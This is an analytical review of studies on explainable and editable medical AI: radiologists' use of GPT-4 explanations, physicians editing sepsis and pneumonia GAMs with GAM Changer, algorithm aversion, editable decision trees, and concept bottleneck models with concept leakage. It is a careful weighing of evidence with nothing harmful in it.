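Other research on diagnostic support, cited in the radiology study described below, favours the opposite order. Suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and had little effect afterwards. The two findings are compatible if early advice has more influence. Seeing it early would then help when the model is usually right about the cases a doctor would miss, although waiting would protect the cases she would have got right alone.

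Zewe reports a compromise in which users would state a hypothesis and the AI would then suggest other conditions to consider. This fits tasks such as reading a skin image, where a doctor can record her opinion before consulting the AI. It would help less with an alarm such as Epic's, which is meant to alert staff before they suspect anything, and not at all with a triage score that decides who sees a doctor.

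### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

The most favourable result for explanations comes from specialists working in their own field. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist typed their own diagnosis for 20 cases from a teaching series in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

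One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which this time made the diagnosis as well as explaining it. One saw a single diagnosis, sometimes with a brief reason. Another saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, and the last saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The gains below are in percentage points over the group without AI, with 95% confidence intervals.

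| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first; 80% for any | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists with step-by-step reasons also did 7.2 points better than those with a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). This comparison is a better test of explanations, because both groups had AI. But GPT-4 also got one more case in 20 right when asked to reason step by step. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times out of ten, so the extra correct case could have added up to 4.5 points even if nobody had read the reasons. Its contribution would be smaller if some radiologists would have solved that case anyway.

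Spitzer and colleagues ran several further analyses to deal with this and other differences between the groups:

- When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience, expertise and familiarity with technology, step-by-step reasons were 15.1 points better than no AI. The lead over a single diagnosis was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant. The text gives the same 7.0 points and the same interval for another comparison, so one of the two is probably a slip.
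- When they adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, the lead over no AI fell to 4.6 points and the lead over a single diagnosis to 2.5.
- When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with a single diagnosis.
- When they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 95.8% with the list. The explanations had no significant effect.

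The restricted comparison is the cleanest but has the least room to show a benefit, because radiologists without AI already got 77.6% of those cases right. The adjustment for time and length may remove part of the benefit of reasons, since they could help by making radiologists take longer over a case. The analyses give good evidence that step-by-step advice is better than no AI, and weaker evidence that adding reasons is better than giving a single diagnosis alone.

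### Following right and wrong diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often a radiologist's answer matched GPT-4's. The skin experiment's accuracy figures could not show this for physicians. The ranges below cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. When GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasons, it never paired a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, so that cell has one figure instead of a range.

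| Advice | Matched a correct diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasons are compared with the list of five. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasons as with hardly any. The step-by-step group did better mainly because GPT-4 gave those radiologists more correct diagnoses and they accepted slightly more of them.

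The radiologists also do not seem to have relied on checking the reasoning. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty explanation, those given step-by-step reasons agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was sound. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the explanation. This did no harm in those cases, but it suggests that errors in the reasoning did not lead them to reject answers.

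The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are taught to consider several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete, so physicians stop looking for other diagnoses. The list also put the right answer first less often than the other kinds of advice did, and radiologists tended to follow the first entry.

These figures rest on few errors. GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and five when it gave a single diagnosis, and these were not necessarily the same cases. A radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may also have made the mistake independently rather than deferred to it. A larger experiment could find that reasons help with some kinds of error.

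### Why the three experiments differ

The three experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. Explanations did not clearly make people better at rejecting wrong advice in any of them, compared with seeing the prediction alone. Heat maps made little difference to clinicians, written reasons made lay people worse, and radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with an explanation as without one. The results differ mostly in how much the explanation helped when the model was right.

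Some of that difference comes from what the explanation described. A heat map describes the model, whereas GPT-4's text mostly describes the patient. If the text mentions a mass in the liver, a radiologist can check the scan for it. The text can therefore help as a second opinion even if the mass isn't what led GPT-4 to its answer.

Checking a claim about the patient takes knowledge. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one, because she has no clear idea how irregular a border has to be. The radiologists knew the field and the primary care physicians knew some of it, which fits the order of the results. But the tasks also differed, so the order doesn't prove that expertise was the cause. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had medical training and still accepted biased predictions. They could score 73% alone on their yes-or-no questions, so they had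 much more accuracy to lose than the physicians looking at skin images.

Whether deferring to a model improves accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Lay people with AI scored 75.8%, but the AI alone scored 83.3%. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists. On these tasks, people who copied the AI's answers would have done better than people who used their own judgement. Defenders of the Validation View can fairly cite this against anyone who treats all deference as a fault. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, since the participants had only a picture or a short description and could not examine or question a patient.

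It also assumes that the model is equally accurate for every kind of patient. In the skin experiments, the researchers had trained the image model to perform similarly on light and dark skin, and its advice narrowed the gap in lay people's accuracy between light and dark skin from 3.2 to 1.7 points. Xu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Matthew Groh and others, in which a tool that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap among primary care physicians. Jabbour's age model is a starker example of uneven accuracy, because its errors fell on people over 80. A clinician who has learned to trust a model on most patients has little warning when a patient belongs to a group for which it is less accurate.

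If explanations mainly make clinicians use a model's advice more, they are worth adding when testing has shown the model to be accurate for the patients concerned, but harmful when the model has an undetected bias. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before a hospital starts using a model. An explanation at the bedside is a poor substitute, because the clinician has only a few minutes and doesn't know there is anything to find.

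### Other studies and the age of the models

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, which is similar to what Jabbour's group found for its accurate model.

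Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to different kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give another answer, scored better than two rival methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts. Higher trust is also not clearly a benefit, because lay people in the skin experiment trusted written explanations exactly when they should not have.

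Many evaluations of medical AI do not measure how explanations affect decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for imaging at the bedside or in clinics. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and only two showed them to the people using the system. None tested whether users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

The models in the three experiments are old as of October 2026. Jabbour's group finished its survey in January 2023. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the version of GPT-4 that the radiologists used dates from February 2024 and was already 21 months old when they saw its advice. Newer language models would probably get more of these cases right, so following their advice would help more on average. Their wrong answers may also be harder to catch, because doctors would see fewer of them and the explanations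 would be better written. The existing figures for deference don't show how these two effects would balance out.

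## Physicians edit pneumonia and sepsis risk models with GAM Changer

The clinicians in those experiments could follow or reject a model's advice, but they could not change the model. A doctor who noticed that the age model was wrong about one 80-year-old could not correct its prediction for the next. Editing a model can fix an error for every later patient, and GAMs are the easiest models to edit because a person can redraw one curve at a time.

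*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free program that lets doctors redraw these curves without writing code. The team, which included Caruana, came from Microsoft Research, two US universities and NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. Two physicians on the team used the program on the pneumonia model with the asthma term and on a model of sepsis in children.

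### What a doctor can see and change

The user loads a trained GAM and a sample of patient records into a web browser. The program shows the shape function of one feature at a time, starting with the feature that affects predictions most. The function's graph has steps because training divides a measurement such as age into narrow ranges, called bins, and gives each bin one score in log odds. A score of zero is the feature's average contribution, so a positive score raises the predicted risk.

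The doctor draws a box around some of the steps and chooses a tool:

- Move drags the steps up or down.
- Interpolate replaces them with an even slope from one end to the other.
- Align gives them all the score of the first bin, the last bin or their average.
- Delete sets them to zero.
- The monotone tool makes them rise, or fall, without reversals.

After each edit, the program recalculates the accuracy, the AUC and the numbers of right and wrong predictions. The doctor can see these for the whole sample, for the patients in the selected range, or for one group, such as women. For every other feature, another panel compares how the patients in the selected range and all patients are distributed across the bins, and lists the features with the largest differences first.

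The program also keeps a history of edits, each with a time and a note that the doctor can expand to explain the change. The doctor can return to any earlier version and must confirm every edit before saving the model.

### How the monotone tool works

To make a curve rise, GAM Changer uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve to the original that never falls. "Closest" means that it minimises Σ nᵢ(gᵢ − fᵢ)², where nᵢ is the number of patients in bin i, fᵢ is the old score and gᵢ is the new one. The standard way to find this curve is simple:

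1. Read the scores from left to right.
2. Where a score is lower than the one before it, merge the two bins and give both their average, weighted by the number of patients in each.
3. If the merged score is now lower than the score to its left, merge that bin as well.
4. Carry on until no score is lower than the one before it.

Suppose the curve for high temperatures has these four bins (the numbers are invented):

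| Bin | Patients | Old score | New score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Only the third score is out of order. Merging it with the second gives (30 × 1.20 + 10 × 0.80) / 40 = 1.10, which is above 0.90 and below 1.40, so the procedure stops.

Isotonic regression removed both the dip and the peak before it. Ten patients now have a higher predicted risk and 30 have a slightly lower one. The method always raises some scores and lowers others, because it replaces them with a weighted average that lies between them. A doctor who wants to fill dips without lowering anyone's predicted risk would have to raise the low bins by hand.

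### The sepsis model for children

One of the physicians had trained the sepsis model on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model used seven measurements, including temperature, breathing rate and blood pressure, and 83 keywords, such as "fever" or "fall", from the note recording why the child had come in. Its AUC was 0.865 on the 20% of the data held back for testing.

The model predicted whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had it. If every doctor missed a child's sepsis, that child counted as not having it. Like Epic's alarm, the model learned partly from what doctors already suspected.

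The physician shared a screen with three other researchers on a video call and made each edit after discussing it with them. Blood pressure and breathing rate are expressed as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

| Feature | What looked wrong | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Peak in risk at 96°F (35.6°C) | Even slope from 95 to 96.5°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F riskier than 95°F |
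| Temperature | Dip at 103–104°F (39.4–40°C) | Flattened | Doctors may have delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked |
| Temperature | Small dips at 104–105.5°F (40–40.8°C) | Made to rise | The dips had no physiological basis |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls when the rate is more than 21 below normal | Flattened | The fall had no physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate | Risk goes up and down from 7 to 40 above normal | Made to rise | Faster breathing should only add to the risk |
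| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls when pressure is more than 15 below normal | Raised to the score at −15 | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk goes up and down from 60 to 80 above normal | Even slope | The pattern had no physiological explanation |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk jumps at more than 95 above normal | None | These readings are probably errors, but a false alarm is safer |

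The physician was most concerned about the dips at high temperatures. A child could die because their fever fell in one of these dips and the model raised no alarm. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

Clinical knowledge also affected the choice of tool. The monotone tool removed the reversals in breathing rate and kept most of a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. An even slope would have removed the reversals too, but it would have erased the plateau. The plateau was worth keeping because children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, often breathe at that rate and seldom need treatment for sepsis.

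The group's reasoning about the breathing curve was less secure. The curve was lowest at 5 breaths below normal, and they chose not to edit it. They explained that healthy adults breathe 12 to 15 times a minute, although the official normal range runs up to 20. That may be true of adults, but these patients were children. People can usually think of some explanation for a curve, so an expert's ability to explain one is weak evidence that it is correct.

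The blood pressure edit rests more on values than on physiology. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had a reading more than 20 below normal, and the group thought most such readings were errors. The edit gives every such reading a score of 0.38, which multiplies the odds of sepsis treatment by e^0.38, or about 1.46, compared with an average reading. Wang and colleagues accept that this may cause more false alarms. They would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because they consider false positives more dangerous there.

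A hospital can also favour false alarms over missed cases by lowering the threshold, but that affects every patient, while an edit can target the readings that worry a doctor most. However, a preference built into several curves is harder to notice than a single threshold, which a hospital can publish and debate. Ward staff also have to deal with the extra alarms, which can easily become too many, as happened with the Epic alarm. Wang and colleagues report the sepsis model's AUC only before the edits and do not estimate how many alarms the edits would add.

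### Age and asthma in the pneumonia model

A machine-learning researcher edited the pneumonia model after discussing the changes with a physician and two colleagues. The model used data from the same patients as the 2015 GAM and had an AUC of 0.853. Its age curve rose from −0.4 for people in their twenties to 0.5 for people in their nineties, which multiplies the odds of death by about 2.5.

The predicted probability of death jumped by 4.89 percentage points between ages 86 and 87. Patients don't become that much frailer in a year, and the group feared that those just under 87 would miss care. They replaced the steps in predicted risk between ages 81 and 87 with an even slope.

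After age 100, the risk curve fell to the level of people about 30 years younger. The drop could be due to chance, since there were few patients that old, or people who live that long may be unusually hardy. The group decided that without better evidence it was wrong to risk denying them care, and gave them the same risk score as people just under 100.

This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the edited model wrongly predicted that two patients who survived would die. The panel that compares patients also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, as one would expect at that age.

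An earlier paper on the tool, *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), found the same fall after age 100 in two opaque models trained on these patients. Those models had almost the same AUC as the GAM (0.850 and 0.845), but the fall was harder to detect in them.

The group deleted the effect of asthma, which raised its score from −0.2 to 0. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, the old score would have lowered the prediction to 9.1%. The edit removes that reduction but doesn't make asthma raise the predicted risk, although doctors consider it a danger sign. Wang and colleagues call the change conservative and say that only further experiments could show whether the score should be higher.

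Deleting only the asthma bar may still leave patients without asthma with a slightly higher predicted risk than patients with it, because the program centres each feature so that its scores average zero over all patients. If 10% of patients had asthma and scored −0.2, the others would score about +0.02, and that score would remain after the deletion. The difference is trivial here, but it would be larger for a common condition.

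### How much evidence there is

The evidence for using GAM Changer in medicine consists of these two sessions. The physicians were on the team that built the tool, and no independent doctor checked their edits. The 2021 paper had already described the pneumonia edits, with the same figures, as a hypothetical example, so the later pneumonia session is weak evidence of what a doctor would find without guidance.

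Wang and colleagues also had seven data scientists, two of whom worked in health care, each spend about an hour editing a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. They volunteered through the web page of a software library for building GAMs, so they already knew and presumably liked such models. The study shows that people like them can operate the tool, but it provides little evidence about doctors and none about whether the edits were right.

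The interviews were more informative, because all seven interviewees had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models and most already had ways of removing them. One dropped features whose curves looked wrong to domain experts. Another trained many models and kept one that was accurate and followed the expected trends. GAM Changer records such choices, which makes them easier to see.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues announced that the edited sepsis model would be adapted for a large hospital, where they planned to track its performance over time. They reported no results from patients, though they consider those the most important. They want to judge an edited model by how well it does its intended job, and they treat accuracy on existing data as secondary.

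### Why accuracy cannot show that an edit is right

The program's accuracy figures come from patients whom doctors had already treated. If a doctor raises the score for asthma, the predictions move away from how those patients fared, and accuracy will probably fall. It would also fall if a doctor mistakenly raised the score of patients who are at low risk, so doctors can't use the accuracy figures to tell a good edit from a bad one.

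A second problem is that the 5,000 records came from the data used to train the models, and almost any change to a fitted model makes it fit its training data worse. This made the figures in these sessions even less useful. Wang and colleagues argue in the earlier paper that the edit for people over 100 probably makes the model more accurate on new patients, but they did not test this. Separate validation data would solve this problem but not the first, because new patients with asthma would also have received fast care.

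Accuracy across all patients also barely changes when an edit affects 28 people, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking the selected patients separately. They present the accuracy figures as a warning against accidental damage, and the figures are suited to that purpose, because a doctor who deleted the whole age curve by mistake would probably notice the drop.

Causal evidence could settle whether an edit is right. Researchers would need to know how patients with asthma fare without prompt care, perhaps using data from hospitals where they wait as long as everyone else. Without such evidence, the physicians reasoned that admitting a few people over age 100 unnecessarily would do less harm than turning away people who needed care. That is a reasonable argument for edits that raise the predicted risk, but not for smoothing away the peak at 96°F, because that edit lowered the predicted risk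 for some children.

### Faults that remain after an edit

The same distortion can affect several features, and it may have affected chronic lung disease and chest pain in the pneumonia model. Wang and colleagues describe edits only to age and asthma.

Suppose asthma and chronic lung disease each have a score of −0.2, and a patient with both would otherwise be at the average risk of 10.9%. The model predicts a risk of 7.6% before the asthma score is deleted and 9.1% after. The remaining score for chronic lung disease still lowers the patient's predicted risk, even though the disease makes pneumonia more dangerous. Deleting the asthma score also doesn't change any pair term, such as one that combines asthma with age.

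If a doctor selects the patients with asthma, the panel that compares patients may list chronic lung disease near the top, which gives her a reason to inspect that feature next. The program cannot show whether that feature is distorted, and she has to repeat the search for each feature she edits.

Editing can also remove a useful warning. A careful reader can infer from a curve that makes asthma look protective that treatment has affected the data. Once someone flattens that curve, the model looks medically sensible, and later readers have less reason to suspect the other curves. One of the data scientists, who worked in finance, had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants. This data scientist also wanted the model to be easier to explain over the phone. An edit made for that purpose may not make the model more correct. The edit history preserves the original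 curve, but readers will see it only if they have access to the history and check it.

### Disagreement and prejudice

Experts who read the same curve may want different edits. In the loan model, people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One wanted a consistent trend and expected other features to capture inexperience, while the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth would not have changed it without asking a finance expert.

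Doctors might disagree just as much about whether low blood pressure readings are errors. One physician decided that question for the sepsis model after a discussion with researchers. Having several clinicians propose edits independently would show how much the edits depend on who makes them. Wang and colleagues plan to let several people edit separately and then merge their changes, and they call for guidelines on when to edit.

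Some editors will also make mistakes that harm particular groups. One data scientist said, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." The pneumonia data include the patient's sex, so a doctor who believed that women exaggerate their symptoms could lower the risk score for all women and write a clinical-sounding reason in the edit history. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot rule out harmful bias or deliberate manipulation.

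Checking accuracy among women might expose that edit if the recorded outcomes are reliable, as deaths mostly are. The same kind of check is less reliable for the sepsis model, because the outcome it predicts is treatment. If doctors had undertreated some group of children, an edit that lowered the group's predicted risk could make the model look more accurate for them.

An unedited model keeps whatever prejudice was in its data, so it isn't neutral. Retraining a model until it learns the expected patterns, which one data scientist considered more "objective" than editing, still requires someone to decide which patterns to expect, and that person may keep no record of the models they reject. The best argument for direct editing is that an auditor can see each change and reverse it, but a hospital has to appoint someone to review the changes. It is also legally unclear whether an edited model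 needs new approval.

### Whether editing brings understanding or only acceptance

One data scientist expected editing to increase "trust and acceptance" among a model's users, and Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average, and they earned more for better predictions.

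In the first study, of 288 participants, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. In a second study, the amount of control hardly mattered. Among people who could adjust by 10 points, 71% chose the model, as did 71% of those who could adjust by 5 and 68% of those who could adjust by 2, compared with 47% of those who could not adjust at all.

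People who could adjust the model's forecasts did better because they used the model more, not because their changes improved it. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to a method for the first ten forecasts. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who could change them freely. Those who could make only limited changes were about as accurate as those who could make none. Even so, 30% of the people who had been allowed to make changes later chose to use the model without changing its forecasts, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to.

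These participants changed single forecasts, as a doctor does when she overrides one score, but did not edit the model. If the result carries over to editing, hospitals should interpret it carefully. Clinicians may accept a model because they were allowed to change something, even if the change was tiny or mistaken. Their acceptance is useful when the model is better than they are, as it was in these studies, but it would make decisions worse with a model like the biased ones in Jabbour's experiment.

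Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, tested understanding more directly. They explained a neural network with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about features such as age or cholesterol. One group of participants could only read the tree. A second could rewrite it, and software then built a new network that followed the rewritten rules. A third could also ask the software to improve their rules, and could limit how much it changed them.

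The 43 participants came from a university and had an average age of 22. Each worked on three prediction tasks, covering income, house prices and heart disease. They first saw a guideline, a set of rules derived from one part of the data. The original network had learned from a different part, so that the AI would conflict with the guideline. Chen and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants to predict the AI's answers. The first row below is for the heart disease task with the rules in view, and the other rows cover all three tasks.

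| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants predicted the AI's answer | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that editing improves understanding because people learn more by producing rules than by reading them. That may be part of the reason, but the groups were predicting different AIs. The readers had to learn rules that conflicted with the guideline, while the editors had to remember rules they had written themselves. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing one person's edited rules to someone who had not written them and comparing how well each predicts the answers.

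Editing made the AI more accurate on data like that behind the guideline and less accurate on the data it had originally learned from, although the differences in the last row were not statistically significant overall. It moved the AI towards what people had been told, which helps if that information is true of the patients they will see. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who misunderstand a field can reinforce their errors this way. The software's help recovered about half of the lost accuracy and cut editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes.

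Editing does seem to give people a better grasp of the model they have edited. Hatherley and colleagues value this functional understanding, the ability to predict a model's answers, and it would help a doctor notice when the model behaves oddly. But she could predict the answers perfectly and still be wrong about the disease, especially if her edits have built her own mistakes into the model. Few clinicians in a hospital would edit the model at all. The physician who flattened the temperature curve knows why it is flat, but a night nurse who receives the score still has a read-only model, now with another person's judgement added to it.

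## Correcting image models through named findings or marked regions

Unlike a GAM, a network that reads X-rays has no curves for a doctor to redraw, so researchers have tried two other ways to let doctors correct image models. One is the concept bottleneck model, which lets a doctor correct the named findings behind an answer. The other is to have doctors mark the part of an image that matters, then retrain the network to rely on it.

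### From image to findings to answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design, which works in two steps. A network g turns the image x into scores for a set of named findings, ĉ = g(x). A second, smaller network f turns those scores into the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The image can affect the answer only through the scores, which is why the design is called a bottleneck. Developers can convert an ordinary network by giving one of its layers one cell per finding and training each cell to match what experts recorded.

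Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 data points from a study of people at risk of knee osteoarthritis. The network first scored ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. It then predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 3.

The bottleneck did not make the grades less accurate. The root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was between 0.42 and 0.44 of a grade for the three versions that Koh and colleagues trained, and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On a second task, naming the species of a bird in a photograph, the bottleneck was less accurate. The ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, and the bottleneck versions between 19.9% and 24.3%.

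Knee grading suits the bottleneck design unusually well because radiologists use these findings to decide the grade. For many diagnoses, doctors have no agreed list of findings that is enough to decide the answer, so a bottleneck discards other information in the image that would have helped.

Somebody also has to label the findings in the training images, ten for every knee. But Koh and colleagues found that one bottleneck version trained on about a quarter of the data graded knees as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it.

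### What one correction does

Suppose a model for suspected appendicitis uses a single finding, "appendix enlarged", with a score between 0 and 1 (the numbers are invented). Its second step is:

log odds of appendicitis = −2 + 2.5 × (score for "appendix enlarged")

For one child, the first step gives a score of 0.2. The log odds are −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, a risk of 18%. The doctor looks at the ultrasound, sees that the appendix is clearly enlarged, and changes the score to 1. The model then recalculates the log odds as 0.5 and the risk as 62%.

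Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's scores with the findings radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, a reduction of roughly 0.06 per finding. They corrected the findings in a fixed order worked out on separate images, so a doctor who picked findings at random would probably gain less.

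No radiologist took part in this experiment. The simulation assumes that the person correcting the model is always right and checks the findings that matter. Koh and colleagues think that a radiologist and a bottleneck model together might do better than either alone, but say that only studies with people could establish this. Jabbour's experiment gives a reason for doubt, because clinicians accepted biased predictions even when heat maps revealed the bias. A doctor who trusts the model may leave a wrong score uncorrected, and checking all ten findings takes most of the effort of grading the knee without the model.

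A wrong correction can also do a lot of damage when the answer depends mainly on one finding. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes another system that grades knees from named findings, on the full 0–4 scale. When its developers withheld the evidence on joint-space narrowing, the share of grade 4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%. Hospitals usually consider knee replacement from grade 3 upwards, so an error in this finding could keep a patient from surgery.

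The second step of the appendicitis example is a formula that anyone can read. Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for this step, so a doctor could see the findings but not how the model combined them. When they replaced the network with a simple weighted sum, the model was about as accurate, but correcting the findings improved its predictions less. They could not explain why. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a second step that doctors can read and one that makes better use of their corrections.

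### Ultrasound of children with suspected appendicitis

*Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023) adapted the design to patients who may have several images, none of which shows every finding. The study used 1,709 ultrasound images of 579 children and adolescents admitted to a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, between 2016 and 2021, with one to 15 images per patient. The model therefore extracts features from each image and combines them before scoring the findings.

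The extended version of the model had an AUC of 0.80 for the diagnosis, about the same as opaque networks trained on the same images. Doctors had to label findings for training, but the finished model needs only the images.

Before training, the researchers also used software to paint over measurements and markers that staff had added to the images during the examination. A network could have learned to recognise these marks instead of the disease, much as the COVID-19 detectors used side markers.

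The diagnosis is less certain than the AUC suggests, because a laboratory examined the appendix only in children who had surgery. The researchers counted each of the other 345 children, 60% of the total, as having appendicitis if the appendix measured at least 6 mm across and one of two clinical scores was at least 4. A finding that reflects the size of the appendix therefore predicts the diagnosis partly by definition, and correcting it would improve the model's accuracy for the same reason. To learn whether corrections help the model detect the disease itself, researchers would need to analyze the children who had surgery separately.

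### Information that leaks through the scores

A finding score can encode information beyond the finding it is named for, which is called concept leakage. For example, "appendix enlarged" is a yes-or-no question, but its score can take any value between 0 and 1, and the network can use the exact value to encode something else.

Suppose neither of two children has an enlarged appendix, but one has fluid in the abdomen, which is not on the list of findings. The network has learned to score children with this fluid slightly higher for "appendix enlarged", because that improves its diagnoses.

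| | Score for "appendix enlarged" | Predicted risk | Risk after the doctor sets the score to 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fluid | 0.05 | 13% | 12% |
| Fluid | 0.35 | 25% | 12% |

A doctor would read both scores as "probably not enlarged" and wonder why one child's risk is nearly twice the other's. If she corrects both scores to 0, the true value, she deletes the information about the fluid, and the prediction for the second child gets worse.

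Leakage undermines the main advantage of a bottleneck model, which is that its scores faithfully explain its answer. The answer does depend only on the scores, but they explain it to a doctor only if they measure the findings they are labeled with. If they don't, a doctor who relies on the labels will misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

How much room a network has for this depends on its training. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

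- In independent training, the second step learns from the findings that experts recorded, so it never learns to use anything hidden in the scores.
- In sequential training, the first step learns the findings, and the second then learns from the first step's scores, including any extra information in them.
- In joint training, both steps learn together by minimising L = L_answer + λ Σⱼ L_findingⱼ. The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong findings. A small λ lets the scores drift away from the findings whenever that improves the answer.

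Corrections made the jointly trained knee model more accurate with λ at 1 but slightly less accurate with λ at 0.01, even though every correction was true. Koh and colleagues attribute the drop to scores that matched the real findings less closely. Leakage would have this effect, but so would a second step that had adapted to distorted scores. Independent training gave the largest error of the three methods when nobody corrected anything (0.435, against 0.418 for the others) and the smallest when all ten findings were corrected, so it is the better choice for a hospital that expects its doctors to make many corrections.

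Marcinkevičs and colleagues tried another solution, adding a second set of unnamed values to their model for useful information that the listed findings leave out. Training penalizes overlap between these values and the findings, so that a doctor can correct a finding without the unnamed values counteracting the correction. In the example, the model can represent the fluid in these values, separately from the listed findings. But this also makes part of the model opaque again, because nobody can interpret or correct the unnamed values.

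### Whether a bottleneck prevents shortcuts

Making a network base its prediction on findings such as bone spurs and joint spaces may reduce its reliance on irrelevant cues, such as a hospital's side marker, without eliminating it. Koh and colleagues tested this with bird photos, pasting each species onto its own kind of background for training and then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck versions got 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so each attribute had appeared on many backgrounds in training. The background was therefore less useful for predicting an attribute than for predicting a species.

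The bottleneck versions still got about half the birds wrong, compared with a quarter or less on ordinary photographs. The protection also depends on which findings are used. If bone spurs were more common at one hospital, the first step could learn to score them from that hospital's side marker. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary list of findings would not necessarily make a model more robust.

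A doctor could notice this fault in a single patient, because she would see a high score for bone spurs on a knee without any. Correcting the score would fix only that patient's grade.

### Corrections in ordinary networks

Most image models already in use have no bottleneck. For these, researchers can train a probe, a small additional model that predicts a finding from the network's internal values. In the knee study, probes on the ordinary network had a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck's own scores. Koh and colleagues also point out that even if a probe detects a finding reliably, it is unclear how to adjust the network's internal values to change only that finding.

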